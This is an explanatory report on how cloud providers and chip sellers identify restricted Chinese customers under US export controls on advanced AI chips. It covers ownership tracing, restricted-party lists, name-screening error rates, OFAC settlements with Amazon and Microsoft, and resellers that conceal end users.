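The chip controls, including section 744.24, depend on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. BIS has applied this test fairly consistently since 2023, when it also used it to decide which shipments under one license exception required a notification, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) explain. A headquarters in Hong Kong counts as one in China because the October 2022 restrictions on China also cover Hong Kong, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Advanced Computing Rule* (2023). A provider that traces a customer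 to a Hong Kong parent therefore does not need to prove a link to the mainland.

A customer's place of incorporation determines which register the provider searches, but it does not settle whether the customer is a D:5 company. Anyone can set up a company in Singapore or Delaware within days, and the listed parents of the Chinese technology groups Alibaba and Tencent are Cayman Islands companies. The chip controls still treat both groups as Chinese because their headquarters are in China.

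Ownership share also matters in a separate BIS export rule, which would extend Entity List restrictions to companies in which listed parties own at least 50 percent. BIS has suspended that rule until January 10, 2027, in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

Nationality matters mainly for deemed exports, where BIS uses the foreigner's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. But the 2022 chip rule's new regional stability controls, which cover advanced AI chips, do not apply to deemed exports, according to a Q&A in the National Law Review.

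An individual's nationality is a poor substitute for a company's headquarters because employees do not usually own what they make at work. A nationality test would flag a Chinese citizen training a model for a Dutch company in Amsterdam, even though the Dutch company gets the model, and would miss a Dutch citizen training one for a company in Shanghai. A restricted company could also easily evade the test by having a colleague with another passport open the account. The test would shut out the many Chinese researchers who work for companies elsewhere. A provider may reasonably ask more questions if everyone on a new Singapore company's account lives in Shenzhen, but their passports add little to what their place of residence already suggests.

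### Two Singapore companies

Seletar, an invented company, develops AI software in Singapore. A Cayman Islands holding company owns 60 percent of Seletar, and Seletar's Singaporean founder owns the rest. A Japanese fund owns 40 percent of the holding company, and a company headquartered in Hangzhou, China, owns the other 60 percent. The Hangzhou company has no parent.

The Hangzhou company's share of Seletar is 60 percent of 60 percent:

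0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36

If Seletar pays out its profits and the holding company passes on its share, the Hangzhou company receives only 36 percent. But the Hangzhou company has most of the votes in the holding company, so it can choose that company's directors, who can use the holding company's 60 percent stake to choose Seletar's board. The Hangzhou company therefore controls Seletar unless the other shareholders have negotiated special rights. A third 60 percent layer of ownership would cut its economic interest to 21.6 percent without weakening its control.

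Bedok is another invented Singapore company in the same business. Its Singaporean founder owns 55 percent and the Hangzhou company owns 45 percent directly. The employee who opens Bedok's cloud account is a Chinese citizen, while the one who opens Seletar's is Malaysian.

| Test | Seletar | Bedok |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality of the account's user | Malaysian | Chinese |
| Place of incorporation | Singapore | Singapore |
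| Company's own headquarters | Singapore | Singapore |
| Ultimate parent's headquarters | Hangzhou | No corporate parent |
| Chinese ownership share | 36 percent | 45 percent |
| D:5 company? | Yes | No, unless Hangzhou controls it some other way |

Bedok has more Chinese ownership than Seletar, and its user is Chinese, but only Seletar's rentals count toward the threshold in section 744.24. No ownership cutoff could reproduce this result, because any percentage low enough to include Seletar would also include Bedok.

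The provider may have trouble establishing these facts. For a few dollars it can get an extract from Singapore's company register, which lists the Cayman company as Seletar's main shareholder. It cannot look up who owns the Cayman company. Singapore requires companies to report who controls them, but only public authorities can search the register of those reports. The provider has to ask Seletar for the Cayman company's list of shareholders and the group's accounts. If Seletar refuses, the provider still knows that an offshore company with undisclosed owners controls its customer, which is reason enough to hold back the chips.

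Bedok's shareholders are easier to trace, but it is harder to judge who controls the company. Its register entry names every shareholder, but a private agreement might let the Hangzhou company appoint three of the five directors. The founder might hold 10 percent as the Hangzhou company's nominee, which would raise that company's real stake from 45 to 55 percent. Or the Hangzhou company might have made a loan that it can convert into shares. None of these arrangements has to appear in the register extract, and a provider that checks only for a majority shareholder would never ask to see the agreement. It is debatable whether three board seats and a 45 percent stake would make the Hangzhou company Bedok's "ultimate parent", so a careful provider would ask BIS or count Bedok's rentals toward the limit.

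Suppose one person owns 65 percent of the Hangzhou company. That person controls every company in the chain, but their interest in Seletar, multiplied through the chain, is 23.4 percent, just under the usual 25 percent threshold for a beneficial owner. A provider that only multiplies percentages would leave out the most important individual.

### The 2024 proposal to make cloud companies identify foreign customers

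In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making this kind of check compulsory for US providers of infrastructure as a service, which rent out processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. The proposal would have applied inside the United States, where section 744.24 does not restrict rentals. Its stated purpose was to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers under false names, attacking American targets and moving to new servers before investigators could trace them, so it was not primarily an export control.

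The proposal would have required every provider to write a Customer Identification Program, a term borrowed from banking. Providers would have had to collect at least each customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers, and the IP addresses from which the customer used or managed the account. They would have had to collect the same information about beneficial owners, defined as individuals who have substantial control of the customer or own at least 25 percent of it. For foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, providers would also have had to verify identity well enough to form "a reasonable belief" about who they were, using documents, other evidence or both, as the provider chose. Providers would have had to keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

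Foreign resellers of US services would have needed their own customer identification programs. A US provider would have had to give the department a copy of a reseller's program within ten days of a request. If the provider had evidence that the reseller was not running one, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. Providers would also have had to certify their own programs every year and state how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer.

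Under one part, providers would have had to report foreign customers who were training large AI models that could help in cyberattacks. They would have reported the existence of the training run and the customer's contact and payment details. The government would therefore have learned about large foreign training runs on American servers, information it does not get from section 744.24.

The legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. Two executive orders applied it, one from January 2021 on cyberattacks and one from October 2023 on AI. They gave the department a way to regulate cloud services without treating them as exports of items. The department could also have banned or restricted accounts, but only for people or countries it linked to malicious cyber activity. A Shanghai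 developer training an ordinary chatbot in Virginia would therefore have had to identify itself, but could then have continued training.

The department had received 21 comments on an advance notice in 2021. Many supported keeping records, but several objected to all or part of the plan. Some said malicious customers knew how to get past identity checks. Most expected substantial costs and asked to be allowed to focus on risky accounts. Others warned that the power to ban accounts would drive foreign customers to foreign competitors, that the checks might conflict with European and Californian privacy law, or that covering American companies' foreign subsidiaries would go beyond the 2021 order.

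The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted much of this. It left out foreign subsidiaries, dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers, let each provider design its own checks and offered exemptions to companies with good security practices. These concessions would have made the rule cheaper to comply with but less useful for enforcing chip controls. The rule would not have covered an American cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary or a Malaysian-owned provider with its servers in Malaysia. It also would not have required providers to record a customer's corporate parent or the parent's headquarters. A provider could have identified Seletar's beneficial owners correctly without recording that the company at the top of the ownership chain was in Hangzhou, although in practice it would probably have noticed.

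The proposal appears to have stalled. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, which removed the main basis for the parts on resellers and AI training. He did not revoke the 2021 order, which he had signed at the end of his first term, so the department could still try to finish the rest of the proposal.

### How often companies fail to ask

The claim that bad customers will evade identity checks is hard to test on cloud companies, but good experimental evidence exists for corporate service providers. These firms set up companies for clients, and international standards require them to identify those clients. In *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers seeking untraceable shell companies to test whether the firms comply.

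The researchers posed as 21 fictitious clients, as Sharman explained in the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014). Some looked harmless, while others had obvious red flags for money laundering, official corruption or terrorist fundraising. *Global Shell Games* covers more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries. The researchers compared the replies to different versions of the email to see what made firms more or less likely to demand identification.

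Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, meaning a notarized photo ID, and a fifth asked for no photo ID at all, according to the University of Texas magazine Life & Letters (2014). *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that firms were less likely to follow the rules when the client offered to pay a premium. Emails that suggested corruption got fewer replies, but also fewer demands for proper identification. Reminding firms of the international rules had no significant effect.

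A company from a rich country is not necessarily a safer customer. Allred, Findley and colleagues (*Anonymous shell companies*, 2017) studied 1,639 incorporation firms in 176 countries and found that those in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, complied less with rules on identifying a company's owners. A cloud provider should not treat the existence of an American or British company as evidence that anyone has properly identified its owner.

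Stricter rules may still help. The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, bringing the total to more than 12,000 emails. Findley (2022) compared the results with a database of changes in countries' financial secrecy and client-screening rules between 1990 and 2015. The initial results suggested "some important areas of correspondence" between the rules and what firms did.

These experiments measured whether firms asked for identification, which is the easiest part of the job. A firm that passed might have accepted a forged passport or a nominee. The introduction to the book by Findley and colleagues describes a case involving GT Group, which formed companies in New Zealand. A court there convicted a woman named Lu Zhang on 74 counts of giving a false address, then quickly released her when it became clear that she knew of no other crimes. The authorities had her real name,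 but she could tell them very little. GT Group had also formed companies that helped launder money for Mexico's Sinaloa drug cartel.

The results probably apply best to small cloud accounts that customers open online. A firm that sells shell companies earns a modest fee from each client and has little reason to investigate. Renting 758 H100s, about the number at the threshold in section 744.24, would cost roughly $13 million a year at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour. For a contract of that size, the provider can afford to hire lawyers and visit the customer's office. However, a restricted customer can easily pay for a well-documented front company, and may offer more than the market price because it has fewer places to rent. If cloud providers respond to a premium as the incorporation firms did, they will sometimes do the least checking on the customers who most need it.

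### What ownership registers contain

An official register of beneficial owners would help if it were reliable and the provider could use it. The United States began building one under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which required most small companies to report their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury Department. FinCEN has since abandoned most of the register. Under a final rule announced on August 11, 2026, US companies and US persons are permanently exempt from reporting, and FinCEN will delete the information US persons have already supplied (U.S. Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The exemption now covers 99.9 percent of companies (Randall, *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn*, 2026).

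Only foreign entities registered to do business in the United States must still report their beneficial owners, and they report only the foreign ones (Resnikoff, Barganz and colleagues, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, 2026). Among these entities, investment funds that pool money from several investors have to name only one non-US person with substantial control, if there is one (McDermott, *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements*, 2026).

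For chip controls, the most important gap is that the exemption covers any company formed in the United States, even one with foreign owners. If the Hangzhou company registered Seletar to do business in Virginia, Seletar would have to report its foreign owners. But the Hangzhou company could instead set up a new Delaware company to rent the same chips, and that company would not have to report anything. Delaware's formation papers do not name a company's owners either.

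Congress limited access to the FinCEN database mainly to government agencies and to banks whose customers had agreed. Cloud providers never had access, so the change matters more for officials who want to know who is behind a Delaware company that is renting chips. They will have to get the answer from the company, its bank or the people who set it up, which may alert the customer.

Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in Oregon on October 27, 2026 to reverse the change, arguing that FinCEN had no authority to exempt nearly every company that Congress meant to cover, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026). They also want to stop FinCEN from deleting the data, which they say would break federal record-keeping rules. If FinCEN deletes the data before they win, companies would have to report again.

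Banks still have to identify the owners of their business customers under a separate FinCEN regulation, the Customer Due Diligence Rule. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes three changes to the rule that FinCEN proposed on November 17, 2026. The proposal would add to the rule an exemption FinCEN had already granted, under which banks don't have to collect ownership information again each time an existing customer opens another account. It would also confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and permission to work when other risks justify it. Banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number when they identify an owner. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

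None of these changes would give cloud providers new duties or new information, and the two about immigration would do little to reveal a parent company in Hangzhou. WilmerHale welcomes the change for existing customers, arguing that asking a customer for the same information again has little value. That is true as long as the owners have not changed. But the change could matter a little to a cloud provider that is reassured by a customer's American bank account, because the bank may have last asked about the owners years ago, when the customer opened its first account.

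## Matching customers against the Entity List and other restricted-party lists

Once a provider has the names of a customer, its parent and its owners, it can compare them with the US government's lists of restricted parties. BIS keeps four of the five main lists, and the Treasury Department keeps the other. A match on a BIS list has only a limited effect on a chip rental, because those lists restrict the supply of items, and BIS has treated computing power as a service rather than an item since 2009.

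### What a match forbids

The Entity List names foreign parties that BIS links to activities against US national security or foreign policy. Under the procedure described in BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), to list a party, officials need reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that it is involved in such activities or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments, sometimes joined by Treasury, can add a party by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

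Each entry lists which items need a license. For many parties, this is everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary laptops. Exporters can always apply, as BIS (2025) noted in a press release, but they can generally expect a refusal.

The Entity List's license requirement applies when the listed party is the buyer, recipient or end user of an item. The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item, and a customer who rents a chip uses it without receiving it. A match with the Entity List therefore did not by itself bar a provider from renting a chip to that customer. The provider could still break the law by sending the customer a server or controlled software without a license.

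Treasury sanctions go much further. The department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List). Unless OFAC grants an exception, US persons may not take part in any transaction that involves the property of anyone on the list, and they must freeze any such property they hold. This generally rules out services as well as goods, so an American provider cannot rent chips to a customer it finds on the SDN List, and may have to freeze the customer's prepayment instead of refunding it.

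A Malaysian-owned provider is not a US person, but the sanctions also cover dealings that pass through the United States, which can include a dollar payment routed through an American bank. Under many sanctions programs, Treasury can add foreign companies to the SDN List for giving material help to people already on it.

The Entity List and Treasury's SDN List often cover different companies. BIS put the Chinese technology company Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, and in 2021 Treasury restricted American investment in Huawei's securities under a program much narrower than the SDN List. Neither measure barred American cloud companies from renting computing power to Huawei.

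| List | Kept by | What a true match restricts | Does it forbid a rental by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | BIS | Supplying the items named in the entry without a license | No |
| Denied Persons List | BIS | Supplying any item subject to the EAR, or helping the person obtain one | Arguable |
| Military End-User List | BIS | Supplying certain items, mostly less sensitive ones, without a license | No |
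| Unverified List | BIS | Using license exceptions, or shipping other items without a signed statement from the recipient | No |
| SDN List | Treasury | Nearly all dealings, including services | Yes, for US persons |

The Denied Persons List mostly contains people and companies that have broken export rules. A standard denial order forbids others to help the denied person gain "possession or control" of an item subject to the EAR. A denied customer who rents a small share of a cloud machine has neither, but sole use of a server for a year is close to control. The order also forbids the denied person to benefit from transactions in exported items, so the customer might violate it even if the provider did not, and a cautious provider would turn the customer away.

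The Unverified List is closer to a warning. It names parties whose receipt of goods BIS could not check, for reasons outside the US government's control. A company can end up on it because its own government refused to let American inspectors visit.

The new section 744.24 does not change these effects, because it depends on where a customer and its parent are headquartered. That test covers Chinese companies that are on no list, but being listed makes no difference to the result. If a data center in Japan has one D:5 customer, which rents 300 H100s, the total is well below the threshold whether or not the customer is on the Entity List. A listed company headquartered in Turkey, with no parent in a D:5 country, does not count toward the threshold.

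A match blocks a rental under the January 2026 policy on selling H200s to China, because the hardware license is conditional on barring restricted parties from using the chips (Federal Register, 2026).

An Entity List match can also put a provider on notice. BIS usually publishes its reason for adding a party, such as support for China's military modernization. An American provider may need a license for services that might assist missile work. If it has read that a customer works on missiles, it will struggle to claim later that it did not know its service might assist that work.

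### From a name to an alert

Providers usually screen with software, because comparing thousands of customers with thousands of listed names by eye is impractical. The software first normalizes names by converting them to capitals and removing punctuation, accents and legal endings such as "Ltd." Without this step, it can miss matches. In November 2019, Apple agreed to pay OFAC $466,912 over dealings with a Slovenian app developer. Apple's screening tool had failed to match "SIS DOO", the name in Apple's records, with "SIS d.o.o.", the name on the SDN List.

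Chinese names also need transliteration, the conversion of characters into Latin letters, which loses information. The company names 华兴 and 华星 are written with different characters, but both become "Huaxing" in pinyin, the standard spelling system in mainland China. One name can also have several spellings. The surname 陈 is usually Chen in mainland China, Chan in Hong Kong and often Tan in Singapore. A company's English name may not be a transliteration. For example, the Chinese name of iFlytek, an AI company that BIS put on the Entity List in October 2019, is Keda Xunfei in pinyin.

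A provider can match Chinese customers more reliably by collecting their names in Chinese characters and comparing them with the characters on a list. OFAC often publishes names in characters, sometimes with the company's registration code, which identifies the company conclusively. Entity List entries mostly give names in Latin letters with aliases and addresses, so the software still has to measure how similar two spellings are.

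A common measure is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into another. The software can convert it into a score between 0 and 1:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer name)

Changing "Krimea" to "Crimea" takes one substitution in six letters, so the score is 0.83. Changing "Huaxin" to "Huaxing" takes one insertion, and the longer name has seven letters, so the score is 0.86. The software therefore gives two unrelated companies, Huaxin and Huaxing, a higher similarity score than two spellings of Crimea.

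Common words raise the similarity scores of different company names. The invented names "Shenzhen Huaxing Technology Co Ltd" and "Shenzhen Longda Technology Co Ltd" score 0.79, because 27 of the 34 characters in the longer name match. "Huaxing" and "Longda" alone score zero. Good software therefore gives little weight to the city, industry and legal form in a name, and also compares addresses and registration numbers.

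The provider sets a threshold, and the software raises an alert for any score above it. At a threshold of 0.80, the software flags both "Krimea" and "Huaxin", but at 0.85 it misses "Krimea" and still flags "Huaxin". No threshold on this measure would catch "Krimea" and ignore "Huaxin", so a person has to review the alerts.

The reviewer looks for facts that distinguish the customer from the listed party, such as a different registration number, address or set of directors. If the customer's file contains only an English name and an email address, the reviewer cannot confirm or dismiss the match without asking for more information. The checks on headquarters and ownership supply some of these facts, so they also make name screening more accurate.

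The provider has to repeat the screening when a list changes. An Entity List addition usually takes effect when BIS publishes it, so a customer that passed one day may match the next. The provider can limit the work by comparing existing customers only with the new or changed entries. It also needs to rescreen a customer whose name, address or owners change.

### Forty-five true matches among 2,045 alerts

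Suppose a cloud company has 200,000 customers, 50 of which are on a restricted-party list. Its software detects 90 percent of the restricted customers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others:

True matches: 50 × 0.90 = 45

False alarms: 199,950 × 0.01 ≈ 2,000

Total alerts: 45 + 2,000 = 2,045

Only 2.2 percent of the alerts, about one in 45, are true matches, because restricted customers are so rare that even a small error rate among everyone else produces far more alerts than they do. If each alert takes 20 minutes to review, one person needs about 17 working weeks to review them all. The software also misses five restricted customers, and no reviewer will look at their files because it raises no alert for them.

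The company cannot reduce both kinds of error by adjusting the threshold. The table compares the example with two other settings, using invented but plausible error rates.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True matches flagged | Restricted customers missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 5% | 49 | 1 | about 10,000 | 0.5% |
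| Middle | 90% | 1% | 45 | 5 | about 2,000 | 2.2% |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 35 | 15 | about 200 | 15% |

At the low setting, the company finds four more restricted customers than at the middle one but gets about 8,000 more false alarms. Reviewers who dismiss hundreds of alerts a week may also start dismissing true matches. If they wrongly clear three of the 45 true matches, the company finds 42 of its 50 restricted customers, or 84 percent.

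The problem is more manageable for chip controls because few cloud customers rent large numbers of advanced AI chips. If only 500 of the 200,000 do so, the company can use the low threshold for them and expect about 25 false alarms, or it could examine all 500 by hand. Checking small accounts this closely is harder to justify, although a restricted company could open many of them.

The 90 percent detection rate also holds only if restricted customers give names resembling those on the lists. Suppose 20 of the 50 sign up through companies with unrelated names. The software would then find about 27 of the remaining 30, or 90 percent, and miss about 23 restricted customers in total. Better spelling comparison would not find the 20 that used unrelated names, because those names are not on any list.

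### Amazon and Microsoft

Published settlements show that large technology companies have made much simpler mistakes. In July 2020, Amazon agreed to pay $134,523 over orders it accepted between 2011 and 2018 from people in Crimea, Iran and Syria, from staff of sanctioned countries' embassies, and from people on the SDN List. According to OFAC (2020), its software did not flag either the unusual spelling or the Crimean city in the address "Yalta, Krimea". It also let through orders for delivery to Iranian embassies.

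In several hundred cases, Amazon's software missed correctly spelled names and addresses from the SDN List, so spelling doesn't explain all of its failures. OFAC attributed the violations mainly to screening that did not fully analyze the customer and transaction data Amazon already had. A better similarity score doesn't help if the software never compares the right field with the list. Amazon could have found this fault by placing test orders under a few listed names, and OFAC suggested routine testing of this kind.

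Microsoft's case, settled in April 2023, is closer to cloud computing because the violations included providing ongoing services from servers in the United States and Ireland. OFAC (2023) counted 1,339 apparent violations between 2012 and 2019, involving about $12.1 million of software and related services. Most involved blocked Russian parties or people in Crimea.

Microsoft's customer screening failed in several ways. In some sales through resellers, Microsoft did not obtain complete or accurate information about the final customer. Where it did know the customer, its systems did not combine the name, address and tax number held in different databases. It was sometimes late to rescreen existing customers after the SDN List changed. The screening also missed Chinese and Cyrillic versions of listed names, although many customers in China and Russia had supplied their details in those scripts.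 It also missed unlisted companies that were at least half owned by people on the SDN List.

Microsoft's screening initially rejected a subsidiary of Stroygazmontazh, a Russian oil and gas contractor that OFAC had put on the SDN List in 2014. Some employees of Microsoft Russia then arranged the subsidiary's orders under a pseudonym. Software cannot match a name that sales staff have replaced, so a provider also needs someone outside the sales team to check who the customer is.

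Microsoft agreed to pay OFAC $2,980,265.86 and settled with BIS for $624,013. BIS credited $276,382 of its amount because of the OFAC settlement, so the combined total was about $3.3 million. HSF Kramer (2023) reports that BIS's part of the case concerned software licensing agreements that Microsoft Russia employees had caused Microsoft's Irish subsidiary to enter into or sell. BIS had a basis for a penalty because software is an item under the EAR. It would have had no such basis if Microsoft had only rented the customers computing power.

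Both penalties were tiny compared with the legal maximums of about $1.04 billion for Amazon and $405 million for Microsoft. Both companies had reported themselves, and OFAC classed neither case as egregious. Amazon paid half the value of the sales involved, and Microsoft paid OFAC about a quarter of the value of its sales. Microsoft may well have spent more on the investigation and corrective measures than on the penalty. It assigned more than 20 Russian-speaking lawyers to read correspondence, and later set up a review team that works in 16 foreign languages. It also began screening customers continuously rather than only at the time of a sale.

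These cases cannot show how often screening fails, because they became known through two companies that looked for their own mistakes and disclosed them. A provider that never tests its software may have the same faults without ever having reached a settlement over them.

### Companies that listed parties own

OFAC treats a company as blocked if people on the SDN List together own at least 50 percent of it, even if the company is not on the list. BIS had no such rule for the Entity List until September 2025, so a listed company's subsidiary escaped the restrictions if it was a legally separate company and BIS had not listed it too. BIS complained that listed companies could get around the restrictions by setting up new subsidiaries, which BIS then had to spend time adding one by one.

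The affiliates rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025, extended the Entity List and Military End-User List restrictions, along with export restrictions on some people on the SDN List, to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly. The rule adds listed parties' stakes together. In BIS's example, one listed company owns 35 percent of Company C and another owns 15 percent, so Company C is subject to the stricter of the two listed owners' restrictions. Company D, half owned by Company C, is also covered.

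The rule tests ownership at each link in the chain instead of multiplying percentages down it. Suppose the Hangzhou company that controls Seletar, the invented Singapore software company, were on the Entity List. The rule would cover the Cayman holding company, which the Hangzhou company owns 60 percent of, and then Seletar, which the holding company owns 60 percent of, even though the Hangzhou company's economic interest in Seletar is only 36 percent. It would not cover Bedok, because the Hangzhou company owns only 45 percent. If another listed company bought 5 percent of Bedok from the founder, the two listed companies' combined stake would reach 50 percent and the rule would cover Bedok too.

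BIS made sellers strictly liable, so a seller could break the rule without knowing who owned its customer, although its ignorance could reduce the penalty. If a seller knew that a listed party owned part of a customer but could not determine how much, it had to resolve the uncertainty, get a license or qualify for a license exception. BIS also treated a listed party's large minority stake in a customer, or board members shared by the two, as a red flag. It acknowledged that the government's combined search tool, the Consolidated Screening List, would no longer include every company subject to Entity List restrictions. Sellers therefore could not rely on matching names alone and would have to research ownership or buy the data from a vendor.

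The affiliates rule covers only foreign companies, so a cloud customer that is a listed company's subsidiary in Delaware does not become restricted through its ownership.

The United States suspended the rule on November 10, 2025, six weeks after it took effect, as part of a trade arrangement with China. Under the arrangement, according to Squire Patton Boggs, China would issue general licenses for exports of rare earths and several other minerals. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the rule to return automatically a year later. Shortly before that date, BIS extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. BIS has not yet considered the public comments on the rule and says it will do so in later rulemaking.

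### What a provider has to check during the suspension

For now, the Entity List again covers the parties named on it and operations that are not legally distinct from them, such as branches (Arnold & Porter, 2025). A branch in another country may not be covered, however. BIS gives the example of a listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia. Before the affiliates rule, a seller needed an Entity List license to supply that office only if BIS had also listed the office or there was information that the item was intended for the Chinese company.

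A provider therefore does not have to add up the stakes that Entity List companies hold in its customers, or seek a license when it cannot determine a stake. It still has to avoid supplying restricted items to the listed companies themselves, including through a subsidiary that it knows will pass the items on. In practice, American companies have to screen customers because OFAC can penalize them for dealing with a blocked person even by mistake, although no general rule requires them to run screening software.

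The suspension does not affect OFAC's 50 percent rule, so an American provider still needs to know whether people on the SDN List own at least half of a customer. It also leaves the headquarters test in place, so chip sellers and data centers still have to trace a customer's ultimate parent. Once a provider has collected these ownership records, comparing the owners' names with the Entity List takes little extra work. Arnold & Porter advised companies to keep assessing affiliates during the suspension to reduce the risk of violations when the rule returns.

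For advanced AI chips, the affiliates rule would matter most where the headquarters test does not apply. Suppose two Chinese companies on the Entity List each own 25 percent of a Norwegian company that has no parent. A seller can now generally send the Norwegian company advanced AI chips without a license, unless the seller knows of a prohibited use or user. If the affiliates rule returned, the seller would need a license. A provider could still rent the Norwegian company chips already in a data center, because the restriction it would inherit from its owners covers the supply of items, not remote use of them.

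## Detecting restricted users behind resellers and intermediaries

A provider can identify its customer correctly and still not know who uses the chips. For example, Kranji, an invented reseller, is owned and headquartered in Singapore and is on no restricted-party list. It rents 1,000 H100s from a Malaysian data center company, which checks Kranji's register entry, owners and bank account and correctly finds nothing wrong. Kranji then rents 800 of the chips to a developer in Shenzhen. These have an aggregate TPP of about 12.7 million, which puts the data center over the threshold in section 744.24. Further research into Kranji's ownership would not reveal the developer.

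Reselling is an ordinary business in which companies bill clients in the clients' own currency, offer technical support and combine capacity from several data centers. Other customers pass on access without calling themselves resellers. For example, a contractor may train a model for a client and hand over the result, so nobody from the client logs in. Section 744.24 may still cover that client.

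### What each company in the chain can see

The hardware seller is often several steps away from the user. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will run them, but others go through server makers, or through a few large distributors and then many more small resellers. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips.

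The table shows what each company normally learns in the course of its business. A contract can give it more.

| Company | What it usually sees | What it usually does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware seller | The order, the buyer, the delivery address, later repair requests | Tenants, logins, how anyone uses the chips |
| Data center landlord | The server owner's lease, visitors, electricity use, network lines into the building | Accounts on the servers, the server owner's customers |
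| Operator of rented whole servers | The customer's contract and payments, which machines it has and for how long, power use, traffic volumes | Activity inside the operating system, which the customer controls |
| Cloud platform | All of the above for its own customers, plus account logins, administrators' settings and chip-usage readings | The customer's code and data, and the people behind a shared or resold account |
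| Reseller | Its client's name, contract, payments and support requests | The physical machines, and the final user if the client also resells |

The reseller is usually best placed to identify the user, and it may be the only company that knows how much one client rents in total. If the reseller Kranji rents 500 chips in Malaysia and 500 in Japan for the same client, each data center's operator knows about only 500 of them. However, Kranji depends on that client for income, so it may be reluctant to report it.

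Little of the information cloud companies hold is both reliable and useful for identifying customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sorts providers' data by how easily a customer could falsify it. The records that might identify a customer come largely from the customer, who can fake many of them, including names, addresses and device information. Billing records of which chips a customer had, and for how many hours, are very difficult or impossible for the customer to alter, but they show how much computing was used rather than who used it. Readings of power use and network traffic fall in between, because customers can change how their programs run, though doing so would probably reduce performance.

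### What a provider can infer about the real user

The easiest mismatch to spot is a large order from a small company. At $2 per chip per hour, 1,000 H100s cost about $17.5 million a year, which is hard to explain if the customer has twelve employees and $3 million in revenue. Someone else may be paying for the chips or using them, but the size of the order doesn't show where they are. A startup that has just raised $50 million looks much the same, and private companies often keep their finances confidential. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing a customer's declared use of computing power with records of its business. In their judgment, which is not based on a test, the check's effectiveness is low because an opponent with moderate resources could defeat it.

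If an unrelated company pays Kranji's bill, the data center learns that company's name and can ask why it is paying. The payer may be an investor, a lender or the office that handles payments for the corporate group. More often, Kranji will pay from its own account with money it has received from its client. Kranji's bank can see both transfers, but the data center sees only the second, and confidentiality rules normally prevent the bank from telling it about the first.

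A login's network address shows where the connection entered the internet, or at least the last network it passed through. Repeated logins from a developer's office network in Shenzhen are good evidence that someone there is operating the machines, but having an engineering office in Shenzhen does not make a Singapore company a D:5 company. An address in Singapore is weaker evidence of the user's location, since many companies route their staff's connections through one office. Encryption hides what the user sends, but the provider can still see the address, the time and the amount of data. The time of day helps little because Singapore, Malaysia and China share a time zone.

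Administrators' accounts can be more revealing, because an administrator decides who else gets access. If all the administrators on Kranji's account use email addresses from one company in Shenzhen, that company probably runs the cluster. It could instead be a contractor Kranji hired to maintain the machines, in which case Kranji should be able to produce the contract. A cloud platform can see these accounts, but an operator that hands over whole servers may know only the person who received the first password. Neither can normally see accounts that a reseller creates in its own system for its clients.

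Data transfers can show where a trained model goes. Heim and colleagues note that providers meter the data entering and leaving their clusters and sometimes charge for it. They expect a large training run to exchange little data with the outside while it is under way, so a large download at the end may be the finished model. A model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A download of that size to a network in Shenzhen would be a good reason to ask who owns the model. But the customer might be storing a backup there, and if the customer encrypts the file, the provider cannot tell whether it contains a model. The provider also sees only the next destination, which may be the reseller's own storage.

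A long, exclusive contract can suggest that a reseller already has a particular client. Resellers with many small clients usually want capacity they can divide up and adjust. If Kranji reserves a whole cluster for three years and asks for the fast connections that large training runs need, the data center should ask whom the cluster is for. But such contracts can also make commercial sense, because they cost less per hour, lenders like the guaranteed income, and some banks and hospitals do not want to share machines with other customers. Kranji may also have promised its client confidentiality. The data center then has to decide whether to accept the contract without knowing who the client is.

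Privacy law limits what providers can do with this information. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an objection that customer identification for cloud providers would conflict with privacy rules. Monitoring what customers do with the chips is harder still, because companies that rent hardware to run their own programs often use it for confidential work. The paper questions whether monitoring the content of that work on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable. Some chips, including the H100, can also process data in a protected area that even the provider cannot read. The provider would still know how many chips the customer had and how much electricity those chips used.

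### Recognizing a training run without seeing the data

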